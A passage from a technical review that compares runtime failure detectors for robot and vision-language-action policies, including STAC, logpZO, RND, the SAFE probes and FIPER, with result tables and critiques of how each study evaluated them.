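In the main comparison, STAC used the constant threshold of its original design, while the other eight scores used time-varying thresholds. Because STAC is a running sum, a failing rollout may have to run longer than a normal success before its total reaches a constant threshold.

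On ordinary Square, successful rollouts took 151 steps on average. STAC detected failures at step 352 on average, late enough that a timer alone would have detected them by then.

An appendix to the study gives STAC a time-varying threshold, which moved the alarm on Square to step 119. Detection became earlier in all eight settings, and it now came before the average successful rollout ended in six of them, the exceptions being Can in both conditions. STAC therefore appeared too slow to be useful largely because of its threshold.

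The effect on accuracy was mixed. The table gives weighted accuracy and includes RND, at nearly the same target false-alarm rate, for comparison. RND's figures are for the flow policy, but the appendix doesn't specify which policy STAC's figures are for, so small differences between the two mean little.

| Setting | STAC, constant threshold | STAC, time-varying threshold | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
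| Square | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Square, camera bumped | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Transport | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Transport, camera bumped | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Toolhang | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Toolhang, camera bumped | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Can | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Can, camera bumped | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The new threshold improved STAC's accuracy in five settings and reduced it in three. On Can with the bump, STAC did no better than a detector that never raises an alarm. It still beat RND on Square and matched it on Toolhang, and RND was far ahead only on Transport and Can. Xu and colleagues didn't rerun the 16-way ranking with the improved STAC, so where it would rank in a fair comparison is unknown.

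A clearer argument against STAC is its computation time, which was 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO on Square and 0.033 on Transport. But Xu and colleagues sampled 256 action chunks per step on every task, while Agia and colleagues used only 32 on tasks with few valid plans. Sampling fewer chunks would narrow the gap, though Xu and colleagues argue that it would also make the score less reliable.

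### On real robots

Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the hardware tests because it was too slow to run in real time. That left SPARC as the only purely action-based score, so the tests provide little basis for comparing the two families and are more useful for judging how well embedding-based scores work outside simulation.

A two-armed robot had to either fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table, or set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. The three test conditions were a person disturbing the towel after the first fold, a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and an unfamiliar green cleaning towel. Xu and colleagues scored each condition twice, once with thresholds set from successes in familiar conditions and once with thresholds set from successes in the test condition. They used two accuracy metrics, which makes 12 comparisons.

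logpZO was in the top three in nine of them and came first in seven. RND was in the top three in eight but never first. PCA-kmeans, which trains no network, was in the top three in seven and came first in one. The clear gap between RND and PCA-kmeans in simulation had almost disappeared.

The samples were small, with 50 test rollouts per condition for the familiar thresholds and 20 for the others. Only about five of the disturbed towel rollouts failed, so catching or missing one failure changes balanced accuracy by about ten percentage points. Most thresholds were also set from too few successful rollouts to guarantee the 5% false-alarm rate. For example, only ten successes set the width of the spill task's threshold for the changed condition.

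When thresholds were set using familiar conditions, most scores flagged most rollouts in the crumpled-towel and green-towel conditions, including many that succeeded. Xu and colleagues observe that these successes were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable if, for example, the robot wipes half the table before finding the spill, but a detector will look better if any success it flags can be relabeled as a failure.

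Setting thresholds with data from the changed condition reduced the problem, but Xu and colleagues first had to collect 14 to 17 successful rollouts with the new towel or the spatula in place. An operator can do this for a planned change, but not before an unexpected object first appears.

### What the learned scores respond to

In simulation, thresholds set using ordinary rollouts still worked after a bump moved the camera. This is a little surprising for a novelty score, because the bump changes every later image from that camera, whether or not the robot succeeds.

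One possible explanation, which Xu and colleagues report as a limitation, is that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple robot state, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on image features. Moving a camera doesn't change the gripper reading. Their examples of well-timed alarms fit this explanation, since logpZO rose when the square slipped out of the gripper and when both arms dropped the hammer. A gripper usually closes further when it loses an object, so the alarm may have needed no visual information. The gripper reading would be useful for detecting drops, but it wouldn't help when the robot firmly grasps the wrong object.

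The post-hoc scores did better under changed conditions than under ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that failures in a changed scene look less like ordinary successes. For example, they may be jerkier, which SPARC would detect. If so, the ranking of the scores depends partly on how many test rollouts come from changed scenes.

### Later tests of the same scores

Other groups have since had less success with logpZO on their own robots. *ARMADA* (2025), a study of robots that hand control to a person when they detect a failure, tested logpZO and STAC on four real tasks. It found that logpZO overfitted badly and raised false alarms on most successful rollouts. STAC did better, which reverses the order Xu and colleagues found in simulation, and the study's own detector beat both. However, the comparison comes from developers of a competing method. They suspect that logpZO's threshold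 relies on rollouts being more similar than they are in real tasks.

Seligmann and colleagues fitted RND and logpZO to the last-layer features of a VLA, in place of their usual Mahalanobis distance. RND performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on most of their real tasks, but logpZO was inconsistent across tasks. Both needed an extra training stage, which increased preparation time from 70 minutes to 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO.

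## Seventeen scores and two probes on vision-language-action models, mid-2025

Xu and colleagues could fit each score to the one task its policy had learned. That doesn't work for a VLA, because a user can give it an instruction for which nobody has collected rollouts. *SAFE*, which Qiao Gu and colleagues published in June 2025, therefore tests scores on tasks that weren't used to fit them. It compares seventeen existing scores with two new probes. Two members of the team also worked on Xu and colleagues' study.

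### Three policies and held-out tasks

OpenVLA outputs one action at a time as seven discrete tokens, six for moving the gripper and one for opening or closing it. π0 generates a chunk of continuous actions by flow matching, and π0-FAST compresses a chunk into discrete tokens. All three models ran each of LIBERO-10's ten long tasks 50 times. OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of rollouts, π0-FAST in 60% and π0 in 85%. A fourth setting uses a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, on two simulated robots with four tasks each.

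In LIBERO, three randomly chosen tasks are unseen and the other seven are seen. Of the 350 rollouts on seen tasks, 60% are used to fit the scores and 40% to test them on seen tasks. In SimplerEnv, one of each robot's four tasks is unseen. The team repeated everything with three different splits and averaged the results.

The team also used the seen-task test to choose each method's settings, so the seen-task results are somewhat optimistic, and more so for methods with more settings to choose from. On π0 in LIBERO, the team searched 135 combinations for one of the probes but only two for STAC. The results on unseen tasks don't have this problem, so they deserve more weight.

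### The action-based scores

Four of the scores read token probabilities. If the policy gave probability pᵢ to the i-th of m tokens it chose, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the distribution it chose from,

Hᵢ = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the possible tokens v,

then the scores are the maximum and the mean of −log pᵢ, and the maximum and the mean of Hᵢ. Suppose OpenVLA gives two values equal probability for one token and is certain about the other six. The maximum entropy is 0.69 and the mean is 0.10. These scores cost almost nothing to compute, but they don't apply to π0, which has no action tokens.

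Another five scores sample ten actions or chunks from the same observation. Total variance adds up the variances of all the numbers in them,

score = trace(cov(A¹, …, A¹⁰)),

and three more versions do this for translation, rotation or the gripper alone. Cluster entropy first groups samples that lie close together. If nⱼ of the ten samples fall in group j,

score = −Σ (nⱼ/10) log(nⱼ/10).

This is 0 when all ten agree, 0.33 when one differs from the other nine, and 0.69 for an even split into two groups. Unlike variance, it doesn't depend on how far apart the groups are. *ReAP* (2026) notes that OpenVLA normally decodes deterministically, so sampling from it is slightly artificial. The samples include alternative actions that the robot would not have carried out.

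The last two are STAC, with ten samples instead of the original 256 or 32, and STAC-Single, which compares one chunk with the next. With a single plan in each batch, the maximum mean discrepancy reduces to

D = 2 − 2s(x, y),

where s is the similarity between the old plan x and the new plan y. This simplification changes what the score responds to. STAC stays near zero when a policy remains evenly split between left and right, but two single draws will disagree half the time, so STAC-Single rises. It therefore mixes inconsistency over time with the spread of the policy's options.

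Drawing ten samples instead of one took 1.5 times as long on π0 and 2.2 times as long on π0-FAST. The team considered that too slow for a real robot and tested the multi-sample scores only in simulation.

### Distances that also use failures

The embeddings come from the VLA's last layer, just before the model produces tokens or a flow direction. That layer yields many vectors per step, one for each token or each point in the chunk, so the team aggregated them, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last.

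Four scores measure distance to stored embeddings. They use Mahalanobis distance, the average Euclidean or cosine distance to the k nearest neighbours (k-NN), or the PCA-kmeans distance to cluster centers. Each one takes the distance to successful rollouts and subtracts the distance to failed ones:

score = d(e, E_success) − d(e, E_failure).

The remaining two are RND and logpZO, the learned novelty scores that performed best in Xu and colleagues' simulations. Here the team trained one copy of each on successes and another on failures, then subtracted one copy's output from the other's. Both scores take only the VLA's embeddings as input, so RND no longer combines observations with actions. *ReAP* later reused the same code but trained both scores on successes only, so the two studies use the same names for different detectors.

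Subtracting a rollout's distance to past failures from its distance to past successes doesn't solve the problem of novelty. Suppose an embedding is a single number, with past successes at 0 and past failures at 4. A rollout at 1 scores 1 − 3 = −2, and a rollout at 3 scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the one nearer the failures correctly scores higher. But if a new task puts every embedding near 10, every rollout on it scores 4 (at 10, for example, 10 − 6 = 4), whether it succeeds or fails. If the new task put every embedding near −10 instead, every rollout would score −4.

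### The two probes

SAFE-MLP passes each embedding through a small two-layer network g, squashes the output to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid σ, and adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Training pushes this sum towards t in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. With y = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the loss for a rollout is

L = y Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − y) Σₜ sₜ.

SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 without summing over steps. Its loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Both probes run in less than a millisecond and usually train in less than a minute.

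Neither probe needs labels marking when a rollout went wrong. Training counts every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including the steps before any mistake. This encourages early alarms, but it also rewards a probe for recognizing scenes where the policy tends to fail.

The embedding-based scores in this comparison all learn from failed rollouts. The action-based scores use labels only to choose a setting or two, and none of them has a trained probe.

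### Rollouts cut to equal length

LIBERO stops a rollout only on success or at the step limit, so a score equal to the elapsed time would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, the team cut every rollout to the length of the shortest one for the same task, then computed the AUROC from each rollout's highest score within that length.

Cutting rollouts at the length of the task's quickest success is a sensible correction, but the metric then tests early prediction. If the quickest success takes 250 steps and the robot drops a pot at step 300, no detector can get credit for noticing the drop. Scores also still depend on where each task is cut. A probe that adds 0.2 per step reaches 40 on a task cut at 200 steps, while one that adds 0.3 per step reaches only 30 on a task cut at 100. On the released π0-FAST rollouts, Li and colleagues found that a clock still scores 0.59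 under this metric because tasks differ in length and failure rate.

### Averages over different settings

The table gives AUROC as a percentage. The last column leaves out OpenVLA.

| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen tasks, three shared settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Cosine k-NN | 81.3 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| STAC-Single | 74.2 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
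| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| Total action variance | 71.3 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Cluster entropy | 68.7 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.3 | 67.5 | 70.3 |
| RND | 74.6 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| STAC | 63.5 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| PCA-kmeans | 64.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Token scores | 48 to 56 | 54 to 62 | none |

In *SAFE*, the MLP probe's average on unseen tasks is about four points higher than that of the best existing score. Cosine k-NN and STAC-Single come next, with almost equal averages. But the averages cover different settings, because neither version of STAC applies to OpenVLA, which has no overlapping chunks, and the token scores don't apply to π0.

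OpenVLA is also the hardest setting. The best result on its unseen tasks is 73.5, lower than the best in any other setting, and logpZO gets only 52.9. The averages for all scores except the two versions of STAC include OpenVLA. When the averages cover only the three settings that all the scores share, logpZO goes from three points behind STAC-Single to three points ahead, and cluster entropy catches up with cosine k-NN.

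SAFE-MLP still ranks first, but it leads logpZO by 2.5 points and the best action-based score by about four. Its first place depends on the SimplerEnv results. On the two remaining LIBERO settings, SAFE-MLP averages 76.9 on unseen tasks, while Mahalanobis distance averages 79.1, logpZO 78.2 and cluster entropy 76.3.

The more robust pattern is in the first two columns, where cosine k-NN, logpZO and Mahalanobis distance lose between 7 and 13 points from seen to unseen tasks, and SAFE-MLP loses about three. Total variance, cluster entropy and both versions of STAC change by no more than two points, as one would expect of scores that aren't fitted to particular tasks. On seen tasks, the better embedding distances beat every action-based score by at least five points on average, but most of that advantage disappears on unseen tasks, and what remains belongs mainly to the trained probes.

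### A different leader for each policy

These are the unseen-task results by setting.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 |
| Cosine k-NN | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| logpZO | 52.9 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.9 | 83.8 | 74.3 | 52.8 |
| STAC | none | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 |
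| STAC-Single | none | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Gripper variance | 64.5 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Cluster entropy | 51.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

STAC performs best on π0-FAST but no better than guessing on π0. The way π0-FAST fails may explain the first result. Its actions become unstable, and the arm moves into odd positions, sometimes out of the camera's view, so successive plans should be inconsistent. The embeddings also change in a recognizable way. In a two-dimensional plot, failures from different tasks fall in the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". Embedding-based and action-based scores both do well on π0-FAST, and the differences among the best scores are tiny compared with the variation between splits.

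OpenVLA more often freezes or shakes in the middle of a task. Its failed rollouts form many small clumps instead of one region, which would make it harder for a distance fitted on some tasks to work on others. SAFE-MLP does better than the distances, so the failures apparently share something that the plot doesn't show.

On π0, gripper variance scores highest at 75.2, and total variance is within 0.01 points of it. Translation alone scores 54.7 and rotation 61.1. The top two scores are probably so close because gripper commands vary over a much larger range than small arm movements and so dominate the total. Total variance would then mostly measure uncertainty about when to grasp or let go. The original STAC drops gripper commands from its comparison. If the version tested here did too, it left out the most useful signal on this policy. STAC-Single's much better result on π0 also fits the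 idea that spread matters more there than change over time.

Mahalanobis distance shows the largest reversal, falling in SimplerEnv from 88.4 on seen tasks to 52.8 on unseen ones, with a standard deviation of 32 across the splits. With three splits, that average and spread mean at least one score must be well below 50, so successes in that split looked more like failures than the failures did. The one-dimensional example produces this kind of error when a new task lies nearer to old failures. The result comes from very few tasks, since each split tests one unseen task per robot.

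Variation between splits weakens the whole comparison. On π0's unseen tasks, the standard deviation is 12 points for SAFE-MLP and 17 for cosine k-NN, so three splits are too few to show that gripper variance is better than either. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues reran the probes with 21 splits. SAFE-MLP's unseen-task score fell from 73.5 to 69.5 on OpenVLA and from 80.4 to 68.4 on π0-FAST, but rose from 73.3 to 79.8 on π0.

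They also kept SAFE-MLP's network and replaced its loss with cross-entropy. On π0-FAST in LIBERO, that change alone raised the unseen-task score from 68.4 to 85.5. On a real robot running OpenVLA, it lowered the score from 83.2 to 71.4. Both changes are larger than most of the gaps between embedding-based and action-based scores, so it is hard to treat any single probe as representative of what embeddings can do.

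### How early the alarms come

With conformal thresholds set on seen tasks, the probes gave the best trade-off between balanced accuracy and detection time on OpenVLA and in SimplerEnv. In the other two simulated settings, they roughly matched the best existing score.

SAFE-MLP often raised an alarm before the point where a person watching the video marked a failure. On π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of failures right after the first step. The arm has barely moved by then, so the probe must be responding to the task or the starting scene rather than to a mistake. An operator may still want to know that a rollout is likely to fail.

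At the other extreme, some failed rollouts looked fine until time ran out, and the annotators marked them as failing at the very end. The policy was probably on the right track but too slow, so these rollouts may show neither a strange embedding nor an inconsistent plan.

### Real robots

The team ran π0-FAST on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, including closing a door, pressing a button, stacking blocks and unfolding a cloth. It collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and held out three tasks in each of five splits. All rollouts of a task ran for the same time, even after the robot had succeeded, so none had to be cut.

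| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| Euclidean k-NN | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Cosine k-NN | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Maximum token entropy | 59.2 | 53.5 |
| logpZO | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| STAC-Single | 45.2 | 38.0 |

SAFE-MLP scores highest in both columns, but 64 is a weak result, and its lead over k-NN is within its standard deviation of six points. All the embedding scores in the table drop by at least 12 points on unseen tasks. A plot of the embeddings shows no clear separation between successes and failures here, perhaps because the tasks and failure modes vary so much.

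STAC-Single does worse than guessing. Reversing its sign would give 62, nearly as good as the best probe, so on this robot less disagreement between plans tends to go with failure. One possible reason is that a stuck arm may keep producing the same plan. The examples on the *SAFE* project page include an arm stuck at the handle of a lid. A robot that keeps running after finishing its task might also produce less consistent plans than before. The test omits the multi-sample scores, so it compares embeddings only with the action-based scores that need the least computation.

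The *SAFE* conference slides add a data set for OpenVLA on a smaller WidowX arm, with 532 rollouts of eight pick-and-place tasks, each 50 steps long. In the 21-split rerun by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, the embedding-based SAFE-MLP reached 88.2 on seen tasks and 83.2 on unseen ones, clearly beating the fixed token scores, a weak baseline in this setting, none of which exceeded 53.3.

### Is token entropy uninformative, or badly pooled?

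Token scores rank last or close to last in almost every setting, but each one crudely reduces a rollout's thousands of token probabilities to a single number. The maximum depends on only one step. The running sum, which the team also tried, is equivalent to the average when rollouts have equal length.

Both can miss a period of moderately high entropy. Consider two rollouts of 200 steps in which entropy is usually 0.2. The successful one has a harmless one-step spike of 2.0 every 20 steps. The failed one has no spikes, but its entropy stays at 1.0 for 20 steps while the gripper fumbles with an object.

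| Way of pooling | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the rollout | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Highest single step | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest 20-step average | 0.29 | 1.0 |

Only the window ranks the failure higher. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, tested this idea on OpenVLA in March 2026. They average the entropy over the seven tokens of each step, then over a sliding window of w steps, and take the highest window:

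score = maxₜ (1/w)(eₜ + … + eₜ₊w₋₁).

They add two refinements, motion weighting and per-axis calibration. Motion weighting multiplies a token's entropy by α if the corresponding part of the action has just changed sign, as happens when the robot shakes, and by 1 − α otherwise. Per-axis calibration then gives each of the seven parts of the action its own weight. An automatic search picks the weights, α and w that give the highest AUROC on labelled rollouts.

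| LIBERO suite | Rollout average | Window | Window and motion | With per-axis calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.936 |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.738 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from the window. Plain maxima did worse than the average, which fits the toy example and may explain why the token scores in *SAFE* did so badly on OpenVLA. The best windows are long, about 50 to 90 steps on LIBERO-10.

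The case for motion weighting is weaker. The weighting adds at most 0.04 to the window's result, and the search chose opposite values of α for different suites. It gave a sign change 19 times the weight of steady motion on Spatial and LIBERO-10, but reversed that ratio on Object and Goal, which contradicts the idea that shaking makes entropy meaningful. The gripper received the maximum weight on all four suites, consistent with the importance of gripper variance on π0.

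These results aren't directly comparable with the 50 to 54 that the token scores reached on OpenVLA's unseen tasks. Tang and colleagues tune on half of each suite's rollouts and test on the other half, so their method learns from labelled failures, although it fits only nine numbers. In a stricter test, the settings tuned on Spatial scored 0.780 on Object, 0.819 on Goal and 0.715 on LIBERO-10, still far above the rollout average.

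Rollout length is a bigger worry. The score covers the whole rollout, and a LIBERO failure runs to the step limit, so it contains more windows than a success and has more chances of a high maximum. Averaging over the rollout doesn't give failures this advantage, so part of the gain from windows could come from rollout length alone.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid that problem by cutting rollouts to the shortest length for each task and testing on unseen tasks. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, fixed token scores got between 47 and 56. A recurrent network trained on the same token probabilities, with success and failure labels, got 72.3, and the same type of network trained on embeddings got 69.0. At least for this policy, the token probabilities contain about as much usable information as the embeddings, but the fixed scores don't use most of it.

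The result holds less well elsewhere. On π0-FAST in LIBERO, the network that takes token probabilities as input scored 82.5, compared with 63.5 for the best fixed score. On UniVLA, another token-based model, it scored 54.4, no better than a fixed score. A new loss, which trains each step's prediction to match the next step's and only the last prediction to match the outcome, raised that to 70.2. With this loss, early steps of a failed rollout no longer automatically count as failures. On the real Franka arm, even this version scored only 57.4 on unseen tasks.

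## Requiring both signals before an alarm, late 2025

In October 2025, Römer and colleagues combined an embedding-based score and an action-based score in FIPER (failure prediction at runtime), a detector that raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds at the same step. Sentinel had instead paired an action-based score with a video model, and the two 2025 comparisons mostly ranked scores one at a time.

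Either score can rise in a rollout that goes on to succeed, but both rising at once is a stronger sign of failure. FIPER and its baselines use only successful rollouts, so no score has the advantage that labeled failures gave the embedding-based scores in *SAFE*.

### Novelty in the policy's own features

The embedding half of FIPER, RND-OE, applies random network distillation to the embedding e from the policy's frozen encoder. As in other versions of RND, the score is the mismatch between a trained predictor f and a fixed random network g:

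score = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖.

The predictor has six layers and the random network has four, so the predictor has enough capacity to match the random network on familiar inputs. Römer and colleagues also tried using raw images as input, but this worked much less well. They argue that an encoder trained with the policy discards visual details that don't affect the actions, and that a detector working on raw images would raise alarms over those details.

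FIPER's baselines include RND-A, which applies RND to action chunks. Comparing it with RND-OE separates the two inputs that Xu and colleagues' version of RND mixed. RND-OE has the higher average accuracy, 0.67 against 0.62, but RND-A does better on two of the five tasks. This comparison is shaky because when Li and colleagues reran the released code, their results for RND-A were within 0.05 of the published ones on only one task. Their results for FIPER, both of its components and logpZO were that close on all five.

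### Entropy instead of variance

The action half, action-chunk entropy (ACE), measures how many different places the sampled plans lead to:

1. Sample 30 to 256 action chunks, depending on the task, from the current observation.
2. Convert them into positions of the robot's hand, and divide space into cells. The width of a cell is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in the calibration rollouts.
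3. For each future step, find the share p of samples in each cell and compute the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p.
4. Add up the entropies of all the steps in the chunk, 8 or 16 of them.

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and ten sampled plans each give its sideways position at one future step. The cells are 3 cm wide.

| Sampled positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten about 20 cm to the left | near 0 | 0 bits |
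| Five about 20 cm left, five about 20 cm right | about 400 cm² | 1 bit |
| Ten spread evenly from 18 cm left to 18 cm right | 132 cm² | 3.3 bits |

In the second row the policy has two good plans, and in the third some of its plans hit the obstacle. Variance gives the second row a higher failure score than the third because the left and right plans are far apart. Entropy doesn't depend on the distance between groups of plans, and it is highest for the third row. If the policy in the second row then settles on the left plan, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, but STAC's score jumps.

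Having several equally good plans still raises the score somewhat, by one bit for two plans and two bits for four, so the threshold has to allow for the number of plans available in the calibration rollouts. Römer and colleagues note that highly varied demonstrations can therefore raise the threshold and hide failures.

Computing the entropy separately at each step keeps the number of cells manageable, since a grid over whole chunks would grow exponentially with their length. But the score doesn't measure how the steps of each plan connect. If half the samples are on each side of an obstacle at two successive steps, the entropy is the same whether every plan stays on its side or some cross through the obstacle.

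ACE also leaves out gripper commands, which carried much of the signal for π0 in *SAFE*. Römer and colleagues tried adding the hand's orientation and saw no improvement, but they don't report trying to add gripper commands.

FIPER's most important blind spot comes from requiring both signals before an alarm. If a policy smoothly and consistently puts an object in the wrong place, the entropy stays near zero, so FIPER raises no alarm however unfamiliar the scene is.

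### Five tasks and some long windows

Three of the tasks, Sorting, Stacking and PushT, are simulated. In Sorting, an arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colors. Stacking, despite its name, only requires one block to be on the target. The two real tasks are Pretzel, in which an arm folds a rope into a pretzel shape, and PushChair. The PushT and PushChair rollouts come from the Sentinel study. Each policy learned one task, by flow matching for Sorting and Stacking and by diffusion for the other three.

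Römer and colleagues used 50 successful rollouts per simulated task, and 10 per real task, both to train RND-OE and to set the thresholds. The test sets contain 400 rollouts for Sorting, 800 for Stacking, 300 for PushT and only 20 for each real task. They averaged the results over five random seeds and ten target false-alarm rates, from 1 to 10%, so that no method would benefit from a favorable target rate.

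FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, a choice supported by two ablations. Summing from the start of the rollout, as STAC originally did, raised accuracy but delayed alarms considerably. Scoring each step separately, as Xu and colleagues did with logpZO, flagged most successful rollouts. A window of up to 15 steps reduced these false alarms with little delay.

The main results use the window length, from 1 to 50 steps, and the threshold type that gave each method its highest average TWA. This treats the methods alike, but the settings were chosen using the test rollouts, so all the results are somewhat optimistic. Used on its own, RND-OE did best with a window of one step, so aggregation doesn't always help under this metric. ACE did best with 45 steps, and FIPER with 25 for one score and 50 for the other.

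Those windows are too long to count as "recent" on some tasks. A PushT rollout lasts at most 38 planning steps and a PushChair rollout at most 22, so a 50-step window never drops a value on either task and becomes a running sum, like STAC's. This is less of a problem because FIPER's threshold changes with time, so the detector compares the sum with those of successful rollouts at the same step. That comparison stops working once a rollout outlasts all the calibration successes. A step counter that Li and colleagues put through the same procedure matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, though not its TWA.

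### A different winner on almost every task

These are averages over the five tasks.

| Score | Input | TWA | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successes left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Both | 0.65 | 0.78 | 92% | 65% |
| ACE | Actions | 0.63 | 0.74 | 92% | 56% |
| logpZO | Embeddings | 0.60 | 0.69 | 55% | 84% |
| RND-OE | Embeddings | 0.59 | 0.67 | 89% | 45% |
| STAC | Actions | 0.57 | 0.68 | 52% | 83% |
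| PCA-kmeans | Embeddings | 0.57 | 0.61 | 99% | 24% |
| RND-A | Actions | 0.56 | 0.62 | 43% | 80% |

The best single score is action-based, but so is the worst by TWA, so the choice of score within a family matters more here than the choice of family. A detector that never raises an alarm gets a TWA of 0.5, so even FIPER's 0.65 is modest.

The next table gives TWA, then balanced accuracy, for each task.

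| Score | Sorting | Stacking | PushT | Pretzel | PushChair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.96 |
| ACE | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.80 |
| logpZO | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.92 |
| RND-OE | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.80 |
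| STAC | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.66 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.88 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| RND-A | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.71 / 0.82 |

RND-A narrowly has the highest TWA on Sorting. PCA-kmeans is highest on Stacking, STAC on PushT, ACE on Pretzel and FIPER on PushChair. FIPER's average is high because it never does badly on a task and does very well on one.

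The performance of a novelty score such as PCA-kmeans can depend heavily on the task. On PushChair, PCA-kmeans flagged every rollout at the first step, including the successes. All the PushChair test rollouts start with the chair in an altered position, so this result resembles the collapse of the embedding distances on Sentinel's resized boxes. On Stacking, PCA-kmeans caught every failure and left 51% of successes unflagged. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.75, well above the 0.59 of a detector that flags every altered scene, so the score must respond to more than whether the scene was altered.

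Missed grasps may explain it. Stacking failures often happen because the arm can't grasp a block, which leaves the arm in the wrong place for that point in the task. Römer and colleagues observe that time-varying thresholds, which PCA-kmeans used, are sensitive to this kind of delay. This sensitivity also produces false alarms when the robot succeeds on its second try.

### Why ACE beat STAC

Römer and colleagues attribute STAC's weak results to tasks with several valid plans. STAC caught 9% of failures on Sorting, 35% on Stacking and 49% on PushT, while ACE caught between 76% and 99%. The explanation is plausible, but they don't check whether STAC's false alarms or high scores cluster when the policy settles on one plan.

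PushT is also a partial counterexample, since STAC has the highest TWA there even though the policy can approach the block from several directions. STAC and ACE have the same balanced accuracy on PushT, 0.71, but STAC caught 49% of failures and flagged 7% of successes, while ACE caught 99% of failures and flagged 57% of successes. Much of the difference in failures caught therefore comes from the choice of threshold. STAC did best with a constant conformal threshold, which is conservative, and ACE did best with the more sensitive time-varying one.

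That can't help STAC on Sorting, where its balanced accuracy was 0.48. Sample size might be part of the reason. The policies produced 256 chunks per step on PushT and PushChair, STAC's two best tasks, but only about 30 on the other three. Agia and colleagues had used 256 on tasks with many valid plans because comparing two varied distributions takes more samples. On Sorting and Stacking, successive chunks also overlap by just four actions. STAC probably used the same samples as ACE, and if so, its estimates were noisy on the tasks where it needed accurate ones.

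### Where the combination helps

On the three simulated tasks, which make up 1,500 of the 1,540 test rollouts, FIPER performs almost the same as ACE alone. Adding the RND-OE requirement changed the failure detection rate by at most one percentage point and the share of successes left unflagged by one to three points.

The gain comes from the two real tasks. On Pretzel, both detectors caught all ten failures. FIPER left 70% of successes unflagged, compared with 64% for ACE, but waiting for the second score delayed its alarms to 0.33 of the maximum length, compared with 0.13 for ACE. FIPER's TWA was lower because the delay outweighed the reduction in false alarms.

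On PushChair, both again caught all ten failures, but the share of successes left unflagged rose from 60% to 93%, which means about three fewer false alarms in ten successful rollouts. FIPER's entire lead in average TWA depends on this reduction, because on the other four tasks ACE averages 0.62 and FIPER 0.60.

Three rollouts are too few to show that the combination is better in general, but it worked as intended on PushChair. Each component alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.80, and together they reached 0.96. RND-OE was also unstable on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across seeds, compared with 0.02 for FIPER.

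### AND against OR

The study also tested a rule that raises an alarm when either score is high. It tried both rules with a conformal band, a constant conformal threshold, and a simpler time-varying threshold that has no guarantee because it treats each step separately.

| Rule and threshold | Failures caught | Successes left unflagged | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
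| AND, constant | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| AND, time-varying | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| OR, conformal band | 98% | 18% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
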